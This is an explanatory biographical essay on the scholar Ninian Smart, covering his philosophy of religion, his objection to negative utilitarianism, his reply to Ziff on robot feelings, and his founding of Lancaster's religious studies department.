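# Ninian Smart: his career from Oxford philosophy to the founding of religious studies at Lancaster

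## How did Smart come to the philosophy of religion?

Roderick Ninian Smart (1927–2001) was a Scottish philosopher and scholar of religion. In 1967 he founded the department of religious studies at the University of Lancaster, by most accounts the first in the United Kingdom. He held that universities should study multiple religions, using history, philosophy and the social sciences, and should not require teachers or students to believe or disbelieve. Many philosophers know him for a short 1958 note against negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and have no separate duty to promote happiness.

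Readers often confuse Smart with his elder brother, the philosopher J. J. C. "Jack" Smart (1920–2012), whose early career was similar. Jack also served with the British Army in Asia, mainly in India and Burma, as Frank Jackson records in *John Jamieson (Jack) Smart (1920–2012)*. He discovered Indian philosophy there, according to the memoir *J. J. C. Smart, 1920–2012*, and in 1948 he took a graduate degree at Queen's College, Oxford, which Ninian entered the same year. Jack then left for the chair of philosophy at Adelaide. The 1950s journal notes signed "R. N. Smart" are Ninian's.

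Much of what we know about Ninian Smart's early intellectual life comes from Smart himself. His main account is *Methods in My Life* (2000), an eighteen-page essay for a collection in which scholars of religion described their craft. "The invention of Religious Studies was a personal thing to me," he wrote. He was in his seventies when the essay came out and was explaining how he had come to found a subject, so he had some reason to see the army and Oxford as steps towards it. Obituaries and reference works supply most of the dates but disagree on several.

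### Chinese and Ceylon, 1945–48

Smart attended Glasgow Academy and joined the army's Intelligence Corps in 1945, when he was about eighteen. In the Corps he learned Chinese through Confucian texts, mainly at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. These texts introduced him to ideas about conduct, ritual and government, so he met a non-Western tradition of thought before he had any university training in the Western one. Stoeber, in *Smart, Roderick Ninian*, specifies that the language was Cantonese, but Smart himself wrote only "Chinese". In *The World's Religions and Ideologies in Interaction*, the opening chapter of his Gifford Lectures, he recalled that learning it in 1945 was "a strange and surprising thing to do", and just what his friends expected of the Intelligence Corps.

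The army then sent him to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, but sources disagree on how long he served there. The Los Angeles Times obituary *Ninian Smart; Professor of Religious Studies and Writer* (2001) places his whole service there, from 1945 to 1948, while *SMART, Ninian*, in Who Was Who in Indology, gives one year. The shorter figure is almost certainly right. By his own account, Smart was learning Chinese in 1945, and he wrote elsewhere that he first encountered Buddhism in Sri Lanka at the age of twenty, which he turned in May 1947. A posting of about a year before his discharge in 1948 fits both statements. The blog post *Ninian Smart and the growth of dilettantism* (2011), which draws on his essay, adds service in India, which the obituaries do not mention.

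The Buddhism he met was Theravada, the school that predominates in Sri Lanka and much of South-East Asia. It has no creator God at its centre, and its practice aims at release from suffering and rebirth. Smart had grown up in the Scottish Episcopal Church, the Anglican church of Scotland, and he later said that he came to love Buddhism and learn from it while remaining a Christian. Theravada also presented a philosophical difficulty, because a philosophy of religion that consists of arguments for and against the existence of God hardly applies to it. This difficulty may have influenced his later work as much as his affection for Buddhism did.

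Smart wrote that these years roused him from his "Western slumber with the call of diverse and noble cultures". The phrase plays on Kant's remark that reading Hume had woken him from a dogmatic slumber. We have only Smart's word for how sudden the awakening felt at the time. His next step looks less like a conversion, because he went to Oxford and studied Latin and Greek.

### Classics, philosophy and the language of religion

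He left the army as a captain, with a scholarship to Queen's College. According to the Gifford Archives' *Ninian Roderick Smart*, he "reverted to his Glasgow major", classics and philosophy. Since he had joined up so young, the phrase probably refers to his school subjects; Jack, not Ninian, took a Glasgow degree. Smart said he dropped Chinese because Chinese and Oriental studies then had "pathetic curricula", though only his memory supports this. He may also have returned to classics because he already knew the languages and the scholarship gave him a chance to use them.

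Classics was also a normal route into philosophy. The first part of the Oxford course covered Greek and Latin literature, and the second, called Greats, covered ancient history and philosophy, including modern philosophy. Several of the leading Oxford philosophers of the time had taken it. Smart arrived at Oxford a Marxist, but during his first long vacation he turned to social democracy and what he called an intense liberalism, largely through reading Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper's book also contains the proposal about suffering that Smart attacked in the 1958 note.

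At Oxford, Smart learned linguistic analysis, which approaches philosophical problems by examining how people use words and statements. Gilbert Ryle, one of its leaders, gave a well-known illustration in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the university is. He has all the facts about the buildings, but he takes "the university" to name another building, when people use the term for how the things he has already seen are organised. Ryle thought philosophers had made the same kind of mistake about the mind. The analysts had turned against an older generation of British idealists, such as F. H. Bradley, who had constructed systems about reality as a whole. Many analysts disliked being told they belonged to a school, since they thought they were simply doing philosophy.

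Religion had fared badly in an earlier, more extreme phase of the movement. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that a statement which is not true by definition has meaning only if some possible observation would bear on its truth. He thought no observation could bear on the existence of a transcendent God, so the sentence "God exists" was neither true nor false. By the time Smart was a student, Ayer's test had lost ground, and philosophers could ask what believers do with religious statements without first proving that such statements mean anything. But in *Contemporary British Philosophy and Christian Belief* (1958), a paper he had read at Oxford Town Hall in January 1957, Michael Foster was still asking whether belief in a Christian mystery conflicts with the philosophers' demand for clarity. Foster defended a philosophy based on revelation.

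Smart applied the Oxford analysts' method to religious language across cultures. The method allows a philosopher to ask how Buddhists use the word "nirvana", what they would accept as a reason for a statement about it, and how this differs from the way Christians talk about God, without deciding whether nirvana or God is real. The analysts mostly studied ordinary English and seldom made such comparisons. Smart later said that linguistic analysis had come close to "cross-cultural study" but stopped short because it remained too captive to "our language" and to "various assumptions of our culture". Though made in hindsight, his criticism fairly describes a method that takes its evidence from what English speakers would ordinarily say.

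### Where British universities put religion

A student who wanted to learn about religion at a British university around 1950 would normally have studied Christianity in a faculty of theology or divinity. Theology in this sense sets out or defends the claims of a faith. The arrangement was long established. Oxford, Cambridge and Durham had admitted people outside the Church of England to degrees only from the 1850s and 1860s, and training clergy remained a large part of theologians' work. In 1972, according to Church Times, the Murray report was still urging the University of London to move away from a curriculum "dominated by the needs of Christian, specifically Anglican, vocational training".

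In the 1950s, fewer than twenty people in all of British higher education taught or researched any religion except Christianity, according to Adrian Cunningham's obituary of Smart in *The Independent*. This is the best-known estimate, and Donald Wiebe (2001) repeats it in *Ninian Smart*, a tribute by a former student. Cunningham was in a good position to know the field, but he was not a neutral source. He had been one of the two assistant lecturers with whom Smart opened the Lancaster department, according to Lancaster University's *Obituary*, and he gave the number while praising a dead colleague. The number also depends heavily on who is counted. Somebody at the School of Oriental and African Studies had taken Smart through Confucian texts in 1945, and it is unclear whether the twenty should include that kind of language teacher. The estimate is believable as an order of magnitude, and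 the subject would still have been tiny even if the true number were two or three times as large.

In *Methods in My Life*, Smart acknowledged that the comparative study of religion existed in his youth, but complained that scholars had not yet joined it to the social or human sciences. He dated the formation of religious studies proper to the 1960s, with roots in the nineteenth century.

### The thesis

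For his graduate work, Smart returned to the religions he had met in the army. He consulted R. C. Zaehner, an Oxford scholar of Eastern religions who was writing on mysticism, and applied linguistic analysis to religious doctrines from more than one tradition. He later called the result "the first dissertation in Oxford on philosophy of religion after World War II".

Smart's claim to have been first makes most sense given the two backgrounds just described. Oxford's philosophers had inherited from Ayer's generation the suspicion that religious language was not worth their time, while the theologians had their own faculty and purposes. A thesis that examined religious claims philosophically, without setting out to defend them, belonged to neither field. Smart seems to have meant this kind of work by "philosophy of religion", and in that sense he could well have been the first after the war.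 The claim is harder to credit if it covers all postgraduate work at the university, since theologians also write about arguments for God's existence. Either way, it rests on his recollection, and the Gifford Archives biography cautiously describes the thesis as what he "came to consider" the first.

The same biography calls his thesis B.Phil. work, whereas Who Was Who in Indology lists a D.Phil., Oxford's doctorate, in 1954. The B.Phil. was a new graduate degree in philosophy, which students took by examination and a comparatively short thesis. It is better supported, because the B.Phil. version appears to go back to Smart's own account, and a compiler could easily list a graduate thesis as a doctorate. The year 1954 may still be correct, since Stoeber dates Smart's Oxford studies from 1948 to 1954. Smart would then have finished the degree after he had started teaching elsewhere.

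The date of his first degree is less certain. The Irish Times' *Strong advocate of religious studies* gives it as 1949, only a year after he left the army. That is too soon for him to have finished the full classics course, even with the concessions Oxford made to ex-servicemen. Perhaps he passed the first of its two parts in 1949 and completed the degree a couple of years later.

### Aberystwyth and Yale

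From 1952 to 1955 Smart was an assistant lecturer in philosophy at the University College of Wales, Aberystwyth. None of the accounts of his education includes a theology degree or preparation for the ministry, so he came to the study of religion as a philosopher by both training and employment. Wiebe connects this training with Smart's later view that conceptual analysis separates the philosophy of religion from theology. Because both fields deal with questions of religious truth, many scholars of religion avoided the philosophy of religion altogether. Smart answered that understanding the logical status of a religious idea adds to a person's factual knowledge of the religion.

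Smart spent the academic year 1955–56 at Yale as a visiting lecturer, and while there he studied Sanskrit, the classical language of Hindu learning, and Pali, the language of the Theravada scriptures. He recalled in *The World's Religions and Ideologies in Interaction* that this was "still something only a tiny minority would think of doing". He had left Ceylon seven or eight years earlier. If he finished his thesis by 1954 and began Sanskrit and Pali in 1955, he must have relied largely on translations for what it said about Indian religion, and could use the languages only for the book he later made from it.

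It is hard to judge how much he learned in a year of study. The Irish Times credited him with "prowess" in both languages, and Understanding World Religions lists them beside Latin, Greek and Chinese as parts of a thorough and highly specialised training. Smart did not dismiss expertise in languages, but he thought that nobody should rate it "above conceptual insight". That view is unsurprising from someone who had learned to analyse concepts before he read the scriptures, and a scholar who had spent ten years on Pali manuscripts might have disagreed.

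In 1956 he returned to Britain as Lecturer in the History and Philosophy of Religion at the University of London, a post whose title finally covered both of his interests. He expanded his thesis considerably and published it in 1958 as *Reasons and Faiths*.

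## What did Smart argue as an analytic philosopher?

Smart lectured at King's College London for five years, until 1961. During that time he published a long book on religious language and several short papers on problems that other philosophers had raised. The papers are now better known among philosophers, but the book matters more to his later work.

### Reasons and Faiths

In *Reasons and Faiths*, Smart asked what reasons a believer could give for a doctrine. Philosophers of religion usually examined doctrines one at a time, and nearly always Christian ones. Smart thought that a doctrine had its meaning within a whole scheme of doctrines, and that the scheme depended on what people did and experienced when they prayed, meditated or followed a teacher. He therefore sorted religious language by the kind of experience and practice behind it. Stoeber, in *Smart, Roderick Ninian*, calls this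 a "logical strand" model, with numinous, mystical and incarnational strands.

The numinous strand is the language of worship. Smart took the word from the German theologian Rudolf Otto, who used it for the experience of meeting something holy, overpowering and wholly unlike oneself. The mystical strand is the language of contemplation, in which a person stills the senses and ordinary thought and looks for peace or insight within. The incarnational strand concerns a human figure in whom the divine has appeared, such as Christ or Krishna. It depends on the numinous strand, because people need an idea of a god before they can say a particular man is God.

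On Smart's analysis, the Christian doctrine that God created the world belongs to the numinous strand and the Theravada doctrine that nirvana is unborn and unconditioned belongs to the mystical one, so evidence for the first need not be evidence for the second. Both doctrines concern something beyond the ordinary world, and believers in both traditions say that words fail to describe it. But a Christian who calls God the creator is expressing the distance between a worshipper and the being on whom everything depends. It makes sense to thank this being, to ask its forgiveness, and to wonder why it permits suffering. Nobody thanks nirvana, which did not make anything and does not forgive anyone. A Buddhist who wants to know about it will hear about a path of conduct and meditation that ends craving.

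Many traditions combine strands, and Christianity has all three. Some Hindu schools identify Brahman, the holy power behind the universe, with the self that a contemplative discovers within. Smart read this as combining numinous and mystical language, which explained how an identity that sounds odd could seem natural to people who both worshipped and meditated.

The scheme was an advance on a philosophy of religion that had little to offer Buddhists, but actual religions don't fit it neatly. Sri Lankan Buddhists make offerings before images and relics of the Buddha, which looks much like worship. Smart used types of experience to explain doctrines, but Steven Katz argued in a well-known 1978 essay that a mystic's tradition shapes the experience from the start. If Katz is right, a Buddhist and a Christian contemplative may not share a type of experience that could explain their doctrines.

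In his next book, *A Dialogue of Religions* (1960), Smart pursued the same interest in reasons through a conversation between imaginary believers from several faiths.

### An answer to the argument from evil

"Omnipotence, Evil and Supermen", which Smart published in the journal *Philosophy* in 1961, takes up a more usual philosophical topic, the argument that an all-powerful and wholly good God would not allow evil. Believers often reply that God gave people free will, which they misuse. In 1955 J. L. Mackie and Antony Flew had separately attacked this reply. They argued that a person can freely choose the good on one occasion, so there is no contradiction in a person freely choosing it on every occasion. An omnipotent God could therefore have created only people who always freely choose the good. Since actual people do not, Mackie and Flew concluded that free will does not excuse God.

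Smart called the claim that God might have made people wholly good the "Utopia Thesis". He examined the word "good" and did not dispute Flew's view that a free action can have causes. We call people good, he argued, because of how they deal with temptation, fear and selfish desire. Courage requires danger, and giving away something one never wanted shows little generosity. If God had made people without such inclinations, in a world otherwise like ours, it is unclear whether "good" would apply to them in the sense we understand. If the critic imagines a world quite unlike ours, we know too little about life there to say whether its inhabitants are good. The critic has not described a plainly better creation in either case.

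Smart's argument uses linguistic analysis to defend theism, or at least to counter one argument for atheism. It works best against a critic who imagines people with no temptations. It is harder to see why "good" should not apply to people who feel temptation as sharply as we do and happen to overcome it every time. Believers also call God good without supposing that God struggles against bad impulses. Mackie and Flew both replied in the same journal in 1962. Smart made the Utopia Thesis look harder to state than its defenders had assumed, but he did not refute it. His argument also concerns only human wrongdoing, so disease and earthquakes need a different explanation.

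### The benevolent world-exploder

Smart's most cited piece of philosophy is *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page paper in *Mind*. It begins from Popper's proposal in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* to replace the aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Popper thought ethics would be clearer if we demanded the removal of suffering rather than the promotion of happiness. Smart treated this as a complete moral principle and tested it with an example he called fanciful, "though unfortunately much less so than it might have seemed in earlier times". He was presumably thinking of nuclear weapons.

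His argument runs as follows:

1. According to negative utilitarianism, we ought to do whatever leaves the least suffering.
2. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly.
3. If the ruler does not use it, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
4. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, and on negative utilitarian grounds the ruler has a duty to use it.
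5. Using the weapon would be wicked.
6. Negative utilitarianism therefore leads to a wicked moral judgement.

Smart needed to claim only that some suffering exists, because any amount is enough when happiness counts for nothing. He did not need to say that most lives are miserable or that suffering outweighs happiness, and he did not need to count future generations.

Smart expected readers to agree that using the weapon would be wicked, and gave no argument for it. He suggested that a utilitarian could explain the judgement by pointing to the happiness in many of the lives destroyed. In a footnote he added that conscious experience may be so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of the chance to "drink the daylight", a phrase he took from South Sea Pidgin. He found this thought harder to fit into utilitarianism, and admitted that the metaphysics of the feeling were odd.

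Smart then applied the argument to single killings. If only suffering matters, a painless death benefits the victim. A negative utilitarian might object that the victim's family would grieve or lose a breadwinner, and that society would become chaotic and miserable without a rule against murder. Smart replied that grief out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational, since the victim is better off. The state could prevent chaos by licensing murders, and could permit the painless killing of unwanted children as people permit the killing of unwanted kittens. Even a somewhat painful method might be justified, because a lifetime's toothache and illness will usually outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back".

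Smart included abortion in the same list. He wrote that if medicine could find a harmless method, abortion would be right on negative utilitarian grounds, and he expected readers to count this against the theory. Abortion was then a crime in Britain in most circumstances, and many readers today would not find the conclusion absurd. They might still object to the reason for it, that the fetus gains by never living, which would apply equally to a wanted pregnancy. The murder cases are enough to support Smart's argument without the abortion example.

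Popper had a possible way out, and Smart raised it himself. Popper had set two other principles beside the one about suffering, which Smart abbreviated to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". A ruler who kills everybody is surely a tyrant. Smart answered first that these two principles are not basic, because we can justify them by their effects. Tyranny is wrong because even a kindly tyranny leads to misery in the long run. But after the weapon has gone off "there is no long run to worry about", so that reason no longer applies. His other answer was that, even if the two principles are basic, they conflict with negative utilitarianism in this case, and anyone who takes negative utilitarianism seriously should let it win. The "benevolent world-exploder" would then be the saviour of mankind, "and for that matter of the animals too". (The animals are a slip, or a joke, since the weapon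 in his example destroys only the human race.)

Neither answer is conclusive. The first fails if Popper holds that tyranny is wrong whether or not it leads to misery, as he could. Against the second, a person can take a principle seriously without letting it override every other, and Smart supported the opposite view with little more than the word "surely". His case is much stronger against someone who treats negative utilitarianism as the whole of morality than against Popper.

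### The replies

Smart's brother Jack eventually made much the same point in *Negative utilitarianism*, a chapter in a volume honouring the philosopher John Watkins (J. J. C. Smart, 1989). He argued that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in Ninian's sense. Ninian had noticed that Popper held at least two other principles, and Jack wrote that if Popper had been a negative utilitarian, he would have been a "singularly muddle headed one". Popper had recommended his formula as one principle of public policy among others, which supports Jack's reading. A minister choosing between a hospital and a fireworks display can give priority to suffering without holding a theory about the end of the world.

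The charity point clears Popper but does not answer the objection to negative utilitarianism. Jack Smart had endorsed that objection in his 1973 essay on utilitarian ethics, which is one reason people sometimes credit the 1958 note to him. His chapter with the same title as the note probably added to the confusion, although he names Ninian there as the person who extracted the theory from Popper's remarks.

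The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published the argument before Smart, in his 1955 book *Fyra dygder*, according to Knutsson (2019) in *The world destruction argument*. Hedenius directed it against his own theory that no amount of good could counterbalance certain evils. Smart cited only Popper and probably reached the argument independently. His was the first version in English. Later philosophers who have endorsed the objection include Gustaf Arrhenius, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord.

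Simon Knutsson's article defends negative utilitarianism in detail. He argues that the objection gives nobody a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, because traditional utilitarianism has similar consequences, but he does not try to prove the negative theory true. He compares two rules. On the negative rule, an act is right if no available alternative would result in a smaller sum of suffering. On the traditional rule, an act is right if no available alternative would result in a greater sum of well-being, or happiness minus suffering.

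Suppose the present population's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, a balance of 60. Someone could painlessly kill everybody and replace them with beings whose future would contain 200 units of happiness and 80 of suffering, a balance of 120. If these are the only two options, the traditional rule requires the killing, but the negative rule forbids it because it would double the suffering. Dale Jamieson pointed out in 1984 that utilitarians seemed unable to object to this kind of replacement. Knutsson complains that philosophers have hardly mentioned the point since, but have kept citing the objection to negative utilitarianism.

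He also thinks that the traditional utilitarian's killing is the worse of the two. People object least to killing when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. Killing people to make room for happier ones lacks that justification. The comparison is partly fair, but the vet's animal is in serious pain, while Smart's ruler may be killing contented people to spare them some toothache.

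Knutsson has two answers to this. The first is that sentient beings, taken together, fare terribly. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10 and gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, and he argues that most wild animals also do badly, since many of them die young. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer Smart, whose argument would apply even to a world in which nearly everyone was happy. Knutsson's second answer does address such a world. He denies that positive well-being exists, and if he is right, the ruler destroys nothing of positive value. He writes that he has never detected an experience he would call above neutral, and that his main feeling after major accomplishments has been relief. He recognises that other people describe their experiences differently, and is unsure what more he could say to them. Most readers will think that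 happy lives do contain something good, and will still accept this part of Smart's objection.

Two practical defences do little for either theory. A utilitarian can say that killing everyone would never be the best available act in real life. Negative utilitarians have some reasons to say so, including one that H. B. Acton and Watkins raised in 1963, that creatures capable of suffering might evolve again. But Smart stipulated that the weapon would reduce suffering, so doubts about real weapons do not answer his case. A utilitarian can also recommend that people develop a firm disposition never to kill. As Knutsson observes, the killing would still count as right whenever it had the best results, whatever people's dispositions.

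Knutsson's comparison undermines one sentence of the 1958 note, in which Smart wrote that positive utilitarianism "does better in these matters". It does better in the case of the ruler and the weapon, so long as the lives destroyed would have been happy on balance. If the ruler can also replace the dead, it does no better and may do worse. A critic who rejects both theories can still use Smart's example against negative utilitarianism and Jamieson's against positive utilitarianism.

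### Ziff on the feelings of robots

In January 1959 the journal *Analysis* published "The Feelings of Robots", in which the American philosopher Paul Ziff argued that a robot could not have feelings, however well it imitated someone who had them. Long (2010) sets out Ziff's reasoning in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, which defends a similar view.

Ziff's main argument was about language. He held that only living creatures can literally have feelings, and that a robot is a mechanism. The words "feels tired" apply only to living things, so "the robot feels tired" is contradictory if taken literally. He treated other words for mental activity the same way. A robot may calculate, but it will not literally reason, and it may voice an apology without making one. As Long explains, this is a claim about meaning. Better engineering would not have changed Ziff's mind, because he was not predicting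 that engineers would find the task too difficult or expensive.

He also argued that a robot's behaviour depends on "the whim of the man who makes it". A maker could build one that acted tired after lifting a feather, or cried out in pain when caressed. We could learn about the maker's choices from such behaviour, but nothing about the robot's feelings. Ziff thought the same was true of a robot that groaned at the appropriate moments, because the maker had chosen those moments too.

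Smart later complained that Oxford philosophy stayed too close to the assumptions of its own culture, and the same complaint can be made about the argument from language. English speakers in 1959 had met no robots that behaved like people, so their habits of speech were a poor guide to what they ought to say if they did. Even Long allows that people who had known such machines for a long time might stretch the concept of a mind, though he does not think they would have to. The argument from the maker's choices does not depend on usage in this way, and it does show that behaviour is weak evidence of feeling when somebody has arranged the behaviour to give that impression. Michael Scriven, who had defended a position like Ziff's in 1953 but gave it up by 1960, suggested a way round this difficulty. Engineers might build a robot that could not say anything false, let it learn about feelings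 from great literature, and then ask whether it had feelings.

Both Smart brothers replied to Ziff in the April issue, Jack with *Professor Ziff on robots* (pp. 117–118) and Ninian with "Robots Incorporated" (pp. 119–120). The replies date from 1959, since they are in the same volume as Ziff's paper, though catalogues often give 1958. Jack's reply is not evidence of what Ninian argued. It seems to have attracted more notice than Ninian's. *"The Feeling of Robots" debate* (Okamoto, 2018), which revisits the exchange, is subtitled "Paul Ziff vs. J.J.C. Smart".

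## What did Smart build at Lancaster, and on what principles?

In 1961 Smart left London to become the first H. G. Wood Professor of Theology at the University of Birmingham. In his inaugural lecture he proposed what Wiebe calls a "new natural theology". Natural theologians traditionally argue for God from reason and the natural world, without relying on revelation. Smart wanted them to also consider what scholars knew about other religions.

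Obituarists wrote little about his courses at Birmingham, but his publications show that he worked beyond Christian theology. In 1964, while holding a chair of theology, he published *Doctrine and Argument in Indian Philosophy*. Peggy Morgan, in *Painting a Picture* (2016), recalled hearing him lecture on evil and suffering in Indian traditions at a conference when she was a theology undergraduate, probably during his Birmingham years. He asked whether Indian thinkers posed the problem in the same way as Christian philosophers and whether they reached the same answers. Morgan, whose own degree was entirely about Christianity, turned to a friend and said that this was what she wanted to do.

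### A post for someone "of any religion or none"

The University of Lancaster admitted its first students in 1964. Its planners argued at length about whether to teach theology, but settled on a different aim. According to Lancaster University, the philosopher Frank Sibley described it as teaching about "religion as such, its varieties, history and place in human life". The university then invited Smart, as external assessor, to help judge the candidates for the first appointment, but he became the chief candidate himself. People at Lancaster often told this story, though the obituary doesn't explain how he went from assessor to candidate.

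Lancaster's advertisement said the professor could be "of any religion or none". Some English chairs of theology were still open only to Anglican priests, because the professor also served as a cathedral canon. Lancaster appointed Smart, an Episcopalian, and was not asking for an unbeliever or for someone who would keep quiet about his beliefs. Smart gave students the same freedom, though Wiebe adds that he expected them to be as rigorous as in any other subject.

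Several of the early staff were religious. Two assistant lecturers started with Smart on 1 October 1967. Bob Morgan was a clergyman, and Adrian Cunningham had helped to found Slant, a group of Catholic Marxists at Cambridge. The first lecturer on Islam was James Dickie, a Scottish convert who also used the name Yaqub Zaki. Peggy Morgan thought that others could understand a tradition from the inside only with the help of people who belonged to it.

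### Courses, staff and students

Smart set out his plan in his 1968 inaugural lecture. As *Ninian Smart's inaugural lecture* (2011) summarises it, he wanted students to approach religion through history, phenomenology, anthropology and sociology, psychology, and philosophy. He also wanted them to study modern atheism and religions other than Christianity. Phenomenology of religion means describing belief and practice as they appear to participants, without judging whether the beliefs are true.

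Cunningham taught one of the first courses, on modern religious and atheistic thought in the West. Its reading came to include Friedrich Schleiermacher, a founder of modern Protestant theology, as well as Ludwig Feuerbach and Sigmund Freud, who both explained God as a product of the human mind. By 1970 students could also take a course on the social and political aspects of Christianity. They studied the New Testament partly through recent scholars such as Rudolf Bultmann. Morgan recalled that many theology degrees at the time stopped at the Council of Chalcedon in 451 and required a good deal of Greek or Hebrew. Lancaster made languages optional for undergraduates but expected those who went on to research to know them. This suited Smart's view of languages, but it meant that most undergraduates read Asian scriptures only in translation.

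Buddhist studies was strong at Lancaster from the start. Edward Conze, who translated the Sanskrit "perfection of wisdom" scriptures, came as a visiting scholar, and Michael Pye arrived after six years in Japan. Smart's contacts in Sri Lanka brought a succession of Buddhist monks to write doctorates with him. One of them would not crack an egg, while a very senior monk cooked chicken and ate it with his hosts. Morgan took the contrast as a lesson in avoiding stereotypes.

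Eric Sharpe, a historian of religious studies, joined the department in 1970. Its staff founded the journal *Religion*. The university credits Smart with recruiting students of all nations and faiths, especially postgraduates, and with bringing Lancaster into a scheme for American students to spend their third year abroad.

When Smart left in 1989, he counted 60 Lancaster graduates in religious studies who were teaching in universities around the world. Wiebe, a Lancaster graduate who taught in Toronto, put the number at more than a hundred in 2001, but he included colleges. Another graduate, Brian Bocking, held chairs at the School of Oriental and African Studies and at University College Cork, and helped to found the Irish association for the subject. Bocking later noted that nobody at Lancaster in the early years had anticipated feminist theory or tried to understand gender.

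Smart was less successful in university management. He served briefly as a pro-vice-chancellor, one of the deputies to the head of the university, and resigned over what Lancaster's obituary calls "a matter of principle", which it does not specify. Successive vice-chancellors still listened to his advice.

Colleagues also complained that Smart was never there. In the Times Higher Education article *Losing our religion?*, Reisz (2008) repeated their joke that "God is everywhere, Ninian Smart is everywhere except Lancaster". David Green, one of the first students, wrote to the magazine that he could not remember Smart missing a lecture or tutorial in three years. Both accounts may be right, since Green's three years ended around 1970 and Smart spent half of each year in California from 1976.

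### Was it the first?

British scholars had taught comparative religion long before 1967. Whaling's *A Brief History of the Study of Religion* (2006) dates J. Estlin Carpenter's teaching at Manchester College, Oxford, to 1876. The University of Manchester established a chair of comparative religion in 1904. The letters listed in Archives Hub's *Letters from A.S. Peake* cover the planning of the chair that May and the election of T. W. Rhys Davids, a scholar of early Buddhism, in July. J. N. Farquhar, who wrote on Indian religion, took over the chair in 1923. Lancaster drew on this older tradition when it recruited Sharpe, who had studied and taught at Manchester under a later professor, S. G. F. Brandon.

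Manchester's chair, however, belonged to a faculty of theology, and its professors worked mostly on history and texts. Lancaster opened a separate department, called it "religious studies", and included the social sciences in the syllabus from the beginning. Smart used the term to mean this combination. By that definition Lancaster has a good claim to be first, but the definition is Smart's own. Lancaster was not the first place in Britain where students could learn about several religions.

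The University of Kent says on its *Religious Studies* page that it was among the first British universities with a religious studies department, "alongside Lancaster and Stirling", which is compatible with Lancaster's claim. Lancaster has also advertised its department as "the first to include world religions". If that means the first university department of any kind to teach them, Manchester is a clear counterexample.

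Lancaster University merged the department with politics and philosophy in 2010, and the subject now belongs to its School of Global Affairs. According to its *Global Religions courses update*, the Global Religions BA courses would not run in 2026, and the brochure *Global Religions* lists the subject for 2027 only combined with philosophy, politics or international relations.

### The case for teaching religion in a secular institution

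Smart published his main argument in *Secular Education and the Logic of Religion* (1968), in the department's first years. The book was about schools as well as universities. The Education Act of 1944 required state schools in England and Wales to give religious instruction, which in practice was nearly always Christian. Some critics wanted to abolish the subject, but Smart wanted to keep it and change its purpose.

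Smart's argument began with the study of Christianity. A teacher who wants pupils to understand the New Testament has to tell them some history. Pupils may then ask whether Jesus was the Son of God, which historians cannot settle, so the class needs some philosophy. Anyone who asks seriously whether Christianity is true must also consider the alternatives, including other religions and atheism. Confining the course to Christianity would cut off questions that the course has raised. In his inaugural lecture, he called this the "inner logic" of religious studies.

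Smart concluded that teachers should do more than pass on information, but should not try to convert anyone. They should help pupils understand what religions mean to their followers and ask whether religious claims are true. A committed Christian could teach this way if the questions were left open. This is a good argument against a closed syllabus. It is less help to a teacher with one lesson a week, who has to leave out most of the world's religions and most of the philosophy, whatever the logic of the subject requires.

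### Methodological agnosticism

Smart needed a rule for classes in which believers and unbelievers studied together. He called it methodological agnosticism, which means leaving open, for purposes of study, whether religious claims are true. He later defended the rule in *Scientific Study of Religion in its Plurality* (Smart, 1995), contrasting it with the "methodological atheism" of the sociologist Peter Berger. Berger had treated gods as human projections, which people create and then experience as independent powers. Smart replied that not accepting God's existence is different from accepting that God does not exist. A scholar can record that people experience God, and trace how the experience changes their lives, without taking a view on what caused it.

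Suppose a village holds a festival for a god said to have ended a drought. Someone who explains the god as a projection of the village's authority has already assumed there is no such god. An agnostic would report what the villagers believe, why the festival matters to them, and how it affects who gives orders to whom. A devout villager and an atheist could both accept that account.

The rule is harder to follow when scholars explain an event as well as describe it. A historian who attributes a saint's vision entirely to fever has left God out of the causes, much as Berger would. Smart could answer that the fever explains how the vision came about but does not settle whether the saint saw something real. But the two men were closer than their labels suggest, since Berger had also allowed, in an appendix to *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), that a projection might correspond to a reality.

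Smart thought scholars had to do more than suspend judgement. He liked an American Indian proverb about not judging a man until you have walked a mile in his moccasins, and changed "judge" to "describe". He called this skill "structured empathy", because a scholar needs to understand the beliefs around an action as well as imagine the feelings behind it. His example was a Sri Lankan Buddhist who lays a flower before a statue of the Buddha. An observer who knows only Christian worship might think she is praying to a god.

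### The dimensions of religion

In *Secular Education* Smart also gave teachers a list of six "dimensions" under which they could describe any religion. He added a seventh, the material dimension, in *The World's Religions* (1989). The Buddhist with the flower can illustrate all seven:

- **Ritual:** She makes an offering, usually with a set form of words.
- **Narrative or mythic:** She knows stories about the Buddha's life, his enlightenment and his earlier births.
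- **Experiential:** She may feel calm or gratitude, and other Buddhists seek deeper states through meditation.
- **Social:** She belongs to a community in which lay people support monks, and monks teach lay people.
- **Ethical:** She tries to keep precepts against killing, stealing, lying and other wrongs.
- **Doctrinal:** She has learned that everything is impermanent. A verse that people often recite with the offering compares the fading flower to the body.
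- **Material:** The flower, the statue and the temple are physical things that people have chosen or made.

The example also suggests why Smart needed the seventh dimension. With only the first six, a student could describe the scene at length but treat the statue only as equipment for the ritual. Morgan notes that Smart was adding political and economic dimensions before he died.

Smart's list of dimensions is a good reminder of what to look for. It discourages students from reducing a religion to its doctrines, as philosophers tend to do, or to its social effects. Students cannot use it to work out which dimension matters most in a particular case, or how one affects another. It also does not define religion, since a football club has rituals, stories, strong feelings and a community too. Smart came to regard that breadth as an advantage, because he wanted to study secular outlooks using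 the same dimensions.

### Into the classroom

Smart soon had a chance to try these principles in schools. In 1969 he became founding co-chair of the Shap Working Party on World Religions in Education, a group of academics, schoolteachers and lecturers from colleges of education. He also directed religious education projects for the Schools Council, the public body that developed school curricula in England and Wales. The Irish Times describes separate primary and secondary projects, which ran for most of a decade.

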